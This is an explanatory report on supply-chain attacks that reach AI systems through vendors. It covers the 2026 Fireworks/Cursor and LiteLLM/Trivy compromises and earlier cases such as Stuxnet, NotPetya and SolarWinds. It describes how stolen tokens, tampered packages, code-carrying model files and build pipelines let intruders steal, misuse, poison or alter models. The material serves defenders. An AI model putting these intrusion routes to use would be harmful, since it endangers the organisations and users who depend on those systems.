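# Supply-Chain Attacks on AI Systems Through Vendors and Partners

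## What the AI supply chain is and how an intruder moves through it

In October 2026, intruders got into a cloud host, an inference provider that kept machines there, and a code editor that bought the provider's service, and they offered the editor's users a tampered add-on. The provider, Fireworks AI, runs models for other companies and returns the outputs. The editor, Cursor, lets programmers write code with a model's help. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks on the break-in through its host, and *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) gives Cursor's account of a stolen key that it had issued to Fireworks. It is unclear whether this was all one intrusion. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices from Fireworks and its customers and finds none that confirms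 it. Still, each company depended on the one before, which raises the questions of how far an intruder can get through one compromised vendor, and whether the intruder can change or stop a model or only steal from it.

The AI supply chain is all the outside parties and components needed to build and run an AI system: data, software, models, hardware, hosting and services. A vendor is an outside organisation that supplies one of these, and a partner is a vendor that has access to the organisation it supplies and gives it access in return. A vendor is upstream of those who use what it supplies, and they are downstream of it. Most companies are both upstream and downstream of others. For example, Fireworks is downstream of its cloud host and upstream of Cursor.

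### From training data to daily use

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides an attacker's possible targets into models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. These categories are useful for mapping the supply chain if one follows a single model through them.

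Building a model starts with data, and most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough of it themselves, so they download public datasets or buy commercial ones. The publisher of a dataset usually has no login on the customer's machines, but it can influence the model because whatever is in the files goes into training, including any examples that somebody planted to teach the model a wrong answer. The customer typically gives a labelling contractor's staff an account on its storage, because they have to see the raw data.

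Few teams train a large model from scratch. Most adapt a pre-trained one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The repository has no access to the team's network, but some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. Smith and Ingram cite a count of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and researchers were still finding them a year later. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that puts performance first. The point about formats looks dated, because safetensors, which stores numbers and no code, is now widely used.

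AI models depend on software that other people wrote, including a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and the large number of smaller packages beneath it, many of them written by volunteers. These developers have no account with the customer and don't need one, because their code runs with the permissions of whatever program loads it. On a training machine, those permissions often include reading the dataset and the keys.

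Training also requires specialised chips, which many organisations rent from a cloud host. The host probably has the deepest access of anyone in the supply chain, because its administrators can start and stop the customer's machines and often copy their disks, regardless of any passwords the customer has set inside them. Some hosts sell tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) as a ready-made service, in which case the customer allows an identity owned by the platform to read the customer's storage.

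Before release, engineers often shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for instance by storing each of its weights, the numbers learned in training, in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram point to academic work in which the conversion itself triggers bad behaviour, so the supply chain also includes anyone who supplies a converted model or the tool that converts it.

Many firms then use an inference provider to run the model in daily service, and the provider may hold many of their files. Fireworks AI's *Data security* documentation page lists models, datasets and LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that fit a model to a task) among the things the company stores, all encrypted at rest. Encryption at rest protects the files if someone steals the disk, but it does much less against an intruder who logs in with a valid key, because the system decrypts the files for any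 identity with permission to read them.

A company that uses several AI providers may connect to them through an AI gateway, which is software that routes each request to a provider and holds the keys for all of them. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lists experiment-tracking services, which hold both data and credentials, and notes that malicious code in a widely used gateway library can sit in the path of every request. The researchers work at a Tencent security lab and are presenting their own scanning tool, so they have some reason to overstate the risk, but that doesn't affect their list of what each service holds.

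At the far end of the supply chain, people use the model through an editor, a browser or an office program, and these programs have their own vendors. A support chatbot needs access to customer records, and an assistant that summarises mail needs access to the mailbox. The vendor usually has this access through a token that an employee granted once, perhaps years ago.

### Tokens, environment variables and build pipelines

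A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, certificate or access token. An access token is a string that lets a program act for a user or a service. For example, when someone lets a scheduling app see their calendar, they log in once and the calendar service gives the app a token, which the app presents each time it checks the calendar. The app never receives the password, and the user doesn't have to enter a code from their phone for each check. Unless the service has tied the token to one device or network, a copy works as well as the original until the token expires or someone revokes it.

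Programs usually keep such strings in environment variables, which are settings handed to a program when it starts. For example, a shop's website that emails receipts needs a key to the mail service. If the developer wrote the key into the code, everyone who saw the code would have it, so the developer puts it in the server's settings and the program reads it from there. But all the code running inside the program, including packages written by strangers, can generally read those settings. At Fireworks, intruders read environment variables in which customers had stored keys and tokens.

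A build pipeline is the chain of automated systems that test, assemble and publish software. For example, when a programmer at a bank corrects a misspelt word in its phone app, servers test the new version, assemble it, sign it with the bank's certificate and send it to the app store, and a million phones install it overnight. The pipeline needs powerful credentials to do this, and anyone who controls it can ship code under the bank's genuine signature. Smith and Ingram describe configuration errors in TensorFlow's pipeline that would have let an outsider take over the build machines and create malicious releases. Researchers reported those errors, and Smith and Ingram mention no attack that used them.

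An intruder with a valid credential often doesn't need an exploit, which is a technique for gaining access through a software flaw. The server accepts the credential but cannot identify who is using it. A patch won't help because the server is working as designed, and the log shows a familiar account doing roughly what it does every day.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, has described such an attack from the victim's side. An intruder broke into Salesloft, the vendor of a website chatbot called Drift, and stole the credentials that the chatbot used to connect to customers' Salesforce accounts. Because the credentials were valid, the intruder did not have to defeat Salesforce's login. Between 12 and 17 August 2025, the intruder copied data from Cloudflare's Salesforce account, where Cloudflare kept its support cases. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August. Hundreds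 of other organisations lost data in the same way. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to call a service. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all, but the intruder could have used any of them to try to get further into its systems.

### Three ways in

The Drift case is an example of abused vendor access. The intruder took over the access the vendor already had to the customer's data.

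An intruder who uses tampered software does not have to log in to the customer's systems, because the customer installs the software. In late 2022, Smith and Ingram recount, somebody published a package under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch's nightly test builds, and the standard installer fetched the false one when users ran an ordinary update. The false package collected usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from the user's home directory and sent them out.

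The remaining way in is a flaw in a platform that many customers share. Such a platform depends on tenant isolation, the separation of customers who use the same machines. If it fails, an intruder may need only an ordinary account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a weakness in the permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. A training job submitted there ran under one of the platform's own identities, which by default had far more rights than the job needed, including the right to read all the datasets that the customer's project kept in cloud storage.

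Many security teams take their vocabulary from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK has separate entries for tampered software and abused access. Its entry on supply-chain compromise covers tampering with a product, or with the channel that delivers it, before the customer receives it. MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018), last revised in May 2026, covers intruders who break into an organisation that already has access to the intended victim and then use that access, often through the third party's own valid accounts. The entry's examples include IT contractors, managed security providers and firms that maintain heating and lifts. MITRE warns that such connections may get less scrutiny than the normal routes into a network.

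The distinction matters most on the first day of a response. If the customer closes the vendor's account, that ends the abused access but doesn't stop a tampered package that is already running, and removing the package leaves the account open. Intruders can use both routes, though. MITRE's entry on trusted relationships lists fourteen groups and one campaign, SolarWinds. Most people remember SolarWinds as a case of tampered software, but the same intruders also used accounts at cloud resellers.

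Both entries involve trust relationships in the broad sense, meaning any standing arrangement in which one system accepts another's identity, software or data without checking each time. Examples include a chatbot's token and an automatic update. MITRE's term covers only arrangements that grant access.

### Gaining rights and moving on

An intruder often starts with limited access, such as a chatbot's view of some support tickets or the rights of a single test program. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those first obtained. It can go upwards, to a higher role. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported such flaws in two tools for machine-learning teams, Weights & Biases' Weave and ZenML Cloud. In both, a user with few permissions could become an administrator, which in ZenML's case meant control over critical machine-learning assets. Escalation can also go sideways, to the rights of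 another user of the same rank, as when one customer of a shared hosting platform reads another customer's files.

Lateral movement means going from one compromised system or account to others, within one organisation or across several. Lateral movement and escalation, which gives the intruder more permissions, tend to lead to each other. For example, an intruder with a read-only account finds a password in a log file. The password opens an administrator's account on a second server, and that account can read the keys to a third. Everything an intruder can reach through such steps from one compromised system or credential is called the blast radius.

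MITRE's advice on detection follows the same order: a login from a third party's account, then rights or resources unusual for that account, then movement to other systems from the same session. Any one of these can be innocent, since contractors sometimes log in at odd hours and administrators need administrator rights for their work. MITRE therefore recommends linking the records of all three, which a company can do only if it keeps those records and knows which accounts belong to third parties.

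An intruder moves from one company to another using whatever access the vendor holds. MITRE records that a group it calls POLONIUM used credentials from one IT company to target a law firm and an aviation company downstream. Another group, HAFNIUM, used keys stolen from cloud application providers and data management companies to enter their customers' environments. In such cases, the intruder may be interested in the intermediary only for its keys.

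### Five outcomes

An intruder who reaches a system that holds a model may not be able to do anything to the model. Five outcomes need to be considered separately because each requires a different permission.

| Outcome | What it amounts to | What the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data | Taking prompts, transcripts, training sets or customer records | Read access to the storage or the logs |
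| Copying weights | Taking a model that the intruder can then run elsewhere | Read access to the weight files, and a way to move large files out unnoticed |
| Using a model without permission | Running requests at the victim's expense | A key that may send requests; no access to any file |
| Altering a model | Changing its answers for those who rely on it | Write access to the weights, the training data, or the software and instructions around the model |
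| Disabling a model | Leaving users with no answers, or answers too slow to use | The right to stop or delete the service, or enough requests to exhaust it |

Read access does not imply write access. Cloud storage owners grant permission to read a file and permission to change it separately, like the "can view" and "can edit" settings on a shared online document. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a July 2026 incident in which an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. These findings are compatible because an intruder may be able to read files without being able to change them. However, the company was still assessing the incident, and finding no evidence of tampering at that stage is weaker than establishing that nobody could have written to the files.

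Unauthorised use of a model requires the least access. A key for sending requests does not expose the model's weights, but it is still worth money. In a trade known as LLMjacking, intruders run models on stolen credentials or resell the access. Fireworks linked the intrusions it suffered in October to a group in this trade.

An intruder needs more than write access to put an altered model into use. The server has to load the changed file, and an operator who compares it with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the original, will notice the change. Smith and Ingram recommend such checks, or digital signatures, for every pre-trained model that comes from outside. These checks fail if the intruder controls the build pipeline, because the pipeline will sign the altered model too.

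Smith and Ingram also claim that attackers are shifting from older aims, such as escalating privileges and moving through networks, to manipulating the output of AI systems, which includes slowing the systems, flooding them with false alarms and making them less accurate. They cite many demonstrations that this is possible but much less evidence that intruders are doing it in the field, and several of their real-world examples, including the false PyTorch package, are familiar kinds of theft. Intruders also still pursue the older aims, since they must usually escalate privileges and move through a network before they can alter a model.

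An intruder who gains one of the permissions in the table may also gain others. Yang and colleagues describe inference servers that their operators have left open without any login, where a stranger can use up the computing time, copy the models or poison them. On a better-run system, the intruder's access can grow more gradually, when data they can read contains a credential that grants write access. The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave read-only access to one storage bucket, but the records in the bucket contained further credentials. Using stolen credentials, the intruder reached internal services and eventually replaced files on the server that delivered extensions to users.

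## Four earlier incidents: Stuxnet, Target, NotPetya and SolarWinds

Intruders had been reaching organisations through their suppliers for more than a decade before the AI cases of 2026. Four of those earlier incidents are unusually well documented in public, because investigators analysed the malware, a Senate committee and several courts examined them, and listed companies had to disclose their losses to shareholders. The public record still has gaps, often about how the intruders got from the supplier to the real target.

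### Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, wanted to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The control computers in such a plant are not directly connected to the internet. But in Iran, engineering contractors did much of the work of installing and programming the controllers, the small industrial computers that run motors and valves.

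The evidence that contractors were infected first comes from the worm's own files. Each time it infected a computer, it added the machine's name, domain and network address to an internal list, so a captured copy records the route it took. In 2011 Symantec, an American antivirus company, traced these lists to five organisations but did not publish their names. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) names them, after an analysis of more than 2,000 files. Foolad Technic, Behpajooh and Control-Gostar Jahed built industrial control systems. Neda Industrial Group, which the United States had sanctioned, also worked in automation.

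The fifth name is less certain. One infected machine was called KALASERVER, which fits two Iranian companies. Kaspersky prefers Kalaye Electric, where Iran developed its centrifuges, largely because it would have been a good target. That inference rests on an assumption about what the attackers wanted, and the log doesn't identify the company.

Contractors of this kind keep drawings and control programs for their customers' plants, and their engineers carry laptops and memory sticks into them. The worm exploited both by copying details of projects written in Step 7, the Siemens software for programming controllers, and by spreading on removable drives. It gained permissions through Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and some of its components were signed with certificates stolen from two hardware makers in Taiwan. On a computer with Step 7, it could rewrite the program in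 a connected controller, but it did so only where the equipment matched what its makers were looking for.

The dates show how determined the attackers were. They compiled the 2009 version on 22 June, and it infected a machine at Foolad Technic within hours, too soon for anyone to have brought it there on a memory stick. They infected the same machine again in April 2010. All three versions from 2009 and 2010 infected Behpajooh, and from there the worm got out of control. In April 2010 it spread to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and within two or three months it had infected thousands of systems, including some in Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky attributes this spread to errors or design flaws. TahawulTech, a regional trade publication, lists the steelmaker among the partners the attackers chose as targets, but in Kaspersky's reconstruction it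 was an accidental victim.

TahawulTech also reports as fact that the worm spread from the partners to Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. This is an inference, though a good one. None of the infection chains in Kaspersky's account ends at a machine inside Natanz, and Kaspersky leaves open whether the target was Natanz, the plant at Fordow or somewhere else. Ars Technica's *Stuxnet worm infected high-profile targets before hitting Iran nukes* quotes the journalist Kim Zetter, whose book first named four of the firms, as saying they were "likely chosen" for their connection to Natanz. The timing fits, since international inspectors saw centrifuges go out of service there in late 2009 and early 2010, a few months after the first infections. The infection at Kala, in May 2010, came too late to explain those losses.

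The contractors may have been the second route into Natanz. An older version of the worm existed, and in 2019 Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that an engineer recruited by the Dutch secret service had helped get code into the plant in 2007.

How the worm damaged centrifuges is better established, because researchers could read its code. Symantec found that it ran the motors about a third too fast for 15 minutes and, some weeks later, slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, worked out that the older version attacked the valves instead. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators and the automatic protection system while the pressure rose. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington,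 estimated from inspectors' counts of removed machines that the worm broke up to 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. That model often failed anyway, so other faults may account for some of the removals. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

Contractors routinely brought files and drives into the plant, so being offline did not protect it. Checking those files on a separate machine would have helped somewhat, although a scanner of the time would not have recognised the worm. A speed sensor wired independently of the controllers would probably have helped more, because operators could have noticed the damage as it happened.

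### Target, 2013

Target, an American retail chain, gave Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, remote access to its network for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. The main official account of the breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own forensic work, and they note what those sources left unexplained.

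At least two months before the theft, somebody sent Fazio emails carrying malware, which probably recorded the company's password for Target's billing system. Investigators told the security journalist Brian Krebs that Fazio relied on the free edition of an anti-malware product, which did not watch for infections in real time. A former vendor manager at Target told Krebs that Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. The payment-card industry's security rules required a second factor for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of such a network, so the requirement did not apply, regardless of what intruders could reach from it.

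The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013. Over the next two weeks they tested their malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November they had installed it on most of them. How they got from a billing system to the tills is the least certain part of the attack. A former member of Target's security team thought the billing portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Krebs and the security company Dell SecureWorks suggested that the intruders gained further permissions through a default account belonging to a widely used management product, but nobody has explained how they found its password. The staff report is not quite consistent on this point. In one passage, the intruders appear to have put their malware on the tills directly after using Fazio's credentials to enter the inner network, but in another it is unclear how they could have got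 that far.

The malware read card details from a till's memory just before the till sent them on for payment. The intruders gathered the data on servers inside Target's network and, from 2 December, sent out 11 gigabytes over about two weeks. They sent it between ten in the morning and six in the evening, presumably to hide it in the day's normal traffic. An American security official called the malware incredibly sophisticated, but a director at the antivirus company McAfee thought it unsophisticated and uninteresting. Krebs reported that the basic version sold for around $2,000.

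The intruders took about 40 million credit and debit card accounts, along with the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. The often-quoted total of 110 million victims is an upper limit, since many customers must be in both sets. The theft of customer records is stronger evidence of poor separation between systems than the card theft, which malware on the tills explains. Public reports don't make clear how the intruders reached those records. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the less sensitive ones.

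A faster response would also have limited the loss. Target's FireEye intrusion-detection software raised an urgent alarm on 30 November, when the intruders installed the program for moving data out, and again when they updated it. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The first data left on 2 December, so the security team had about two days to prevent the theft of the card data. It did not react, and it had not let the FireEye software delete malware automatically. The alarm carried only a generic label, and the staff acknowledge that a team used to frequent false alarms could have taken it for another one. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. In September, an assessor had certified that the company complied with the card industry's rules.

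### NotPetya, 2017

M.E.Doc is an accounting program made by Intellect Service, a small Ukrainian company, and businesses use it to deal with the tax authorities. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes it as software that the government required for tax reporting. *The MeDoc Connection* (Cisco Talos, 2017) reports that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, so some firms evidently managed without it. Intellect Service had no account on its customers' networks and could reach them only through the program's update channel.

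The attackers prepared for months. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) examined all the M.E.Doc updates of that year and found a back door in three of them, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The updates in between were clean. ESET thinks the attackers must have had the program's source code, but they do not seem to have controlled the release schedule. On 18 May they sent out different ransomware, which reached few victims. ESET attributes this to a clean update the day before, which had removed the back door from most machines.

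The altered module collected each customer's official company number and the passwords for its email and proxy servers. It sent them to M.E.Doc's own update server inside the program's routine update requests, so a network administrator would have seen an accounting program contacting its maker.

Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, examined that server a few days after the attack, with the vendor's help. On the morning of 27 June, an intruder had logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials, taken full control of the machine and redirected its traffic to their own server. The redirection lasted from 9:11 to 12:31 UTC, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. The intruder then restored the settings, and somebody wiped the intruder's server that evening.

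NotPetya, the program that came through the redirected channel, spread without human direction. According to Microsoft (2017), it searched the infected computer for the credentials of anyone who had logged in there and used them to copy itself to other machines on the company's network. Where that failed, it tried two Windows flaws that Microsoft had repaired in March. It repeated this process automatically, using the permissions it gained on each machine to reach others. Many companies had not installed the repair, but even a company that had installed it on nearly all its machines could still lose them all, because a single unpatched machine might hold an administrator's password that was valid on the others. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries.

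NotPetya encrypted files and damaged the part of the disk from which a computer starts. It also demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the demand was a disguise. Crosignani and colleagues note that the attackers had not arranged to keep track of the decryption keys, so paying could not have helped. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) notes that the men are presumed innocent unless a court finds them guilty.

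Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The best figures come from listed companies elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and the press and found eight that the malware had hit directly and that reported costs:

| Company | Business | Reported cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Pharmaceuticals | 670 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | 400 million |
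| Maersk | Shipping | 300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | 180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | 117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation and transcription software | 92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | 43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | 15 million |

The losses in the table total about $1.8 billion, excluding those of Ukrainian and Russian firms, hospitals and governments. The figures are rough because each company decided which lost sales to attribute to the attack. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) gives Maersk's own estimate as $250 million to $300 million, and the table uses the higher figure. The Department of Justice puts the combined losses of FedEx's subsidiary, a large drug maker and a hospital group at nearly $1 billion, which is less than the table gives for FedEx and Merck alone. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain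 Disruptions* (2021) cites an estimate of $10 billion for all the damage, without a breakdown.

None of the eight was a Ukrainian bank or ministry. Most of the damage abroad seems to have come through subsidiaries. A multinational with an office in Kyiv needed Ukrainian tax software, and the office's computers shared a network with the rest of the group, so one infected machine could spread the malware to the others. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. During that time it kept about 80% of its volume moving by hand, so it did not come to the complete standstill that people often describe.

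Other victims had no Ukrainian office and may have caught NotPetya from a supplier. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, alleged in a lawsuit that the malware had entered its network through a trusted private connection with Nuance, an American company that provided dictation services to hospitals. It cited a forensic analysis. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance* reports that the suit was dismissed. A West Virginia hospital made a similar claim in *Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020), and the judge refused to dismiss that case. Neither ruling establishes how the malware reached the hospitals, because judges don't test the facts when they decide a motion to dismiss. If the hospitals are right, NotPetya passed through two suppliers in a row to reach hospitals that had never used the first supplier's product.

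According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Heritage Valley's two hospitals and dozens of other sites lost patient histories and laboratory records. Its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems were down for about a week, and its administrative systems for nearly a month.

Finally, NotPetya harmed organizations that it never infected but that depended on a company it had. Merck, for example, was infected and could not supply vaccines to the American public health agency. Crosignani and colleagues compared customers of the directly hit firms with similar companies that had no such supplier, and found that the customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points more. They estimate the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times what the directly hit firms reported. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, and the researchers found no effect on the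 customers' own customers. The estimate assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, which is hard to guarantee for firms in so many countries, but the concentration of losses among customers with few alternatives supports it.

Whether the attackers meant to hit foreign companies is disputed. Crosignani and colleagues call the spread inadvertent. Talos thinks the targets were Ukraine and anyone who chose to do business there. The back door had collected company numbers that the attackers could have used to tell one M.E.Doc customer from another, and they still released a program that spread by itself, which counts against pure accident. But such a number identifies a local subsidiary and doesn't show how far the parent's network extends. The attackers may also not have cared whether they hit foreign companies.

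The attackers also gave up secret access to most of Ukraine's businesses when they used the update channel for a destructive attack. Talos infers, with moderate confidence, that they would not have done so without some other way into the targets that mattered most to them.

Installing Microsoft's March patch would have slowed NotPetya, and keeping administrators' passwords off ordinary machines would have slowed it more. Despite being a large multinational, WPP lost only $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated. Talos advised companies with Ukrainian branches to put those branches on a separate network and give them only the access their business required.

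### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor the servers and other devices on a network. Orion has to connect to nearly everything it monitors, and many customers had given it accounts with administrator rights. An intruder who controlled the Orion server could therefore see much of the network and often had passwords for the devices on it.

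The intruders were in SolarWinds' systems by January 2019, and the company has not established how they got in. The American government later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders targeted the build pipeline. CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds brought in, found a program on the build machines that waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. A programmer reading the stored code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished product with its own certificate. The intruders tested this method with harmless code in the autumn of 2019, and customers were downloading the malicious version from March 2020.

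SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of Orion. This is the figure most people remember, but it includes organisations that had the back door and were never entered. The altered Orion lay idle for up to two weeks, then reported the name of the network it was on. The intruders read these reports and in most cases went no further. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, spoke of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later said the intruders had entered fewer than 100 of its customers through Orion. On either count, they followed up on less than one installation in a hundred. NotPetya's creators could also tell their victims apart, but they wanted to cause damage. Spies gain little from entering a network that doesn't interest them, and each additional intrusion is another chance of discovery.

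At the organisations they chose, the intruders loaded further tools, collected administrators' credentials and moved towards the server that handles logins. Many large organisations run their own identity server to check employees' logins, and their cloud email provider trusts it. To read her mail, an employee logs in to her employer's server, which checks her password and the code from her phone. The server then issues a token, a short statement of who she is and sometimes which groups she belongs to, and signs it with a private key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets her in. The service never receives her password, and it relies on the employer's server to have checked the code.

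The intruders copied the private key. With it they could write such statements themselves for any employee, without the employee's password or phone, and the cloud service accepted them because the signatures were genuine. Changing every password would not have stopped this, because the service would accept forged statements until the organisation replaced its signing key. The forgery left one trace, a login recorded by the cloud service with no matching entry on the employer's own server, but few organisations compared the two sets of records. The intruders also added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail, which gave them a way back in that did not depend on any employee's account.

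The SolarWinds intruders used their access to read data, and there is no sign that they set out to destroy anything. The Department of Justice said they might have got into about 3% of its mailboxes. At Microsoft, they viewed source code through an account that had no permission to change it. They also took the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for an employee's login. The altered software had been in circulation for about nine months by then. Victims had to assume that the intruders had read whatever they could reach, and some rebuilt whole systems.

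The name of the incident is somewhat misleading, because the intruders had other ways in besides Orion. Many organisations buy their Microsoft licences from a reseller, which often keeps administrative access to the customer's cloud account to manage them. The intruders took over some of these resellers. In December 2020 Microsoft warned CrowdStrike that, some months earlier, somebody had used a reseller's account to try to read CrowdStrike's email. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's email service. In January 2021 the acting head of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, said that about 30% of the victims his agency had identified had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Investigators also found that the intruders had guessed some passwords.

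A simple firewall rule would have protected Orion's customers, but checking SolarWinds' signature would not have, because the signature was genuine. The back door had to contact its operators over the internet before it could do anything, and a monitoring server seldom needs to reach arbitrary internet addresses. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that blocking the server's outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware and that it had seen this work on some networks, but that the rule was not practical for every organisation. The rule would not have stopped attacks through resellers, whose customers needed to remove administrative rights that the resellers no longer used. Organisations could have made the signing key much harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs tokens without releasing the key.

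### Way in, movement and effect

In two of the four incidents the intruders stole data, and in the other two they destroyed equipment or made computers unusable.

| Incident | Way in | Movement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010 | Infected engineering contractors in Iran | By itself, over local networks and removable drives; the step into Natanz is inferred | Destruction: up to 1,000 centrifuges, by estimate |
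| Target, 2013 | A refrigeration contractor's stolen credentials | By hand, from a billing system to the tills; the exact path is unknown | Theft: 40 million card accounts and the details of up to 70 million customers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A tampered update of Ukrainian accounting software | By itself, with stolen credentials and two Windows flaws; by the hospitals' account, also over a supplier's private connection | Destruction: computers disabled in 65 countries, with reported costs of about $1.8 billion at eight companies |
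| SolarWinds, 2020 | An altered build of monitoring software; separately, cloud resellers' accounts and guessed passwords | By hand, at a small share of those who installed it, and into cloud accounts with forged tokens | Theft: email, documents and source code from nine federal agencies and about 100 companies |

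## Malicious software packages in 2026: LiteLLM and TanStack

The SolarWinds intruders were inside the company for more than a year before its customers downloaded the malicious version of Orion. Attackers can move faster through open-source packages, because small teams publish them, strangers can contribute to them, and many programs install each new version automatically. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that such attacks take far less planning than tampering with a commercial product, although defenders usually notice them sooner. Vanderlee and Carrera write for Google's security teams, which still found few attacks on commercial software in 2025 and early 2026. They also cite a count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in which the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Better scanning may explain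 some of that rise.

In March 2026, intruders published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use. In May, they did the same with 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites. The malware in the TanStack packages reached two computers at OpenAI.

### An AI gateway and the keys it holds

An AI gateway lets a company's programs use models from different providers without handling each provider's key and request format. For example, a bank's chatbot sends every customer's question to the gateway in a single format. The gateway chooses a model, adds the provider's key, forwards the question and records the cost. Each programmer at the bank needs only a gateway key, which the bank can cancel when that programmer leaves. But an intruder who can read the gateway server's settings gets all the providers' keys at once, and one who can change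 the gateway's code can also read the questions and answers.

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is a widely used gateway. Customers can run it as a server or load it into their own programs as a library. When they use it as a library, the providers' keys are usually stored in those programs' environment variables. Keys can leak from a gateway even without an attack. LiteLLM (2026) reported an incident, dated 18 March 2026, in which a logging fault could copy keys in plain text into spending records that administrators could read.

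### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's own pipeline to steal a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the intruders used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

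They also altered versions that people were already using. Many pipelines fetch Trivy through a helper and choose the helper's version by its tag, a label that points to a copy of the code. A project's owner can move a tag to a different copy, and the intruders moved 76 of the main helper's 77 tags. A pipeline could therefore fetch malicious code that evening even if nobody had changed its settings for years. The altered helper stole credentials and then ran a genuine scan, so engineers saw the usual results.

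Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began. However, it lists users as exposed until 21:42 for the scanner and until 05:40 the next morning for the main helper. On 22 March the intruders returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The copy of Trivy in Aqua's paid product was apparently unaffected. Aqua builds that copy with separate repositories, pipelines and credentials, and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

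In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses that could have let the Trivy scanner expose the project's publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, all the pipeline's steps ran in one shared environment, and that environment's variables included the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read the credentials, although it only needed to read LiteLLM's code.

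People who install a package are also trusting every program that runs alongside its publishing credentials, because any of those programs, even a spell checker, can in effect publish the package. LiteLLM's users trusted its name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and PyPI accepted uploads from anyone who had LiteLLM's token. Every program in LiteLLM's build pipeline could read that token, including a scanner made by another company. The scanner's releases in turn depended on a service account that its makers had failed to secure. A bank's chatbot could therefore become unsafe because a company the bank had never dealt with had overlooked a credential three weeks earlier.

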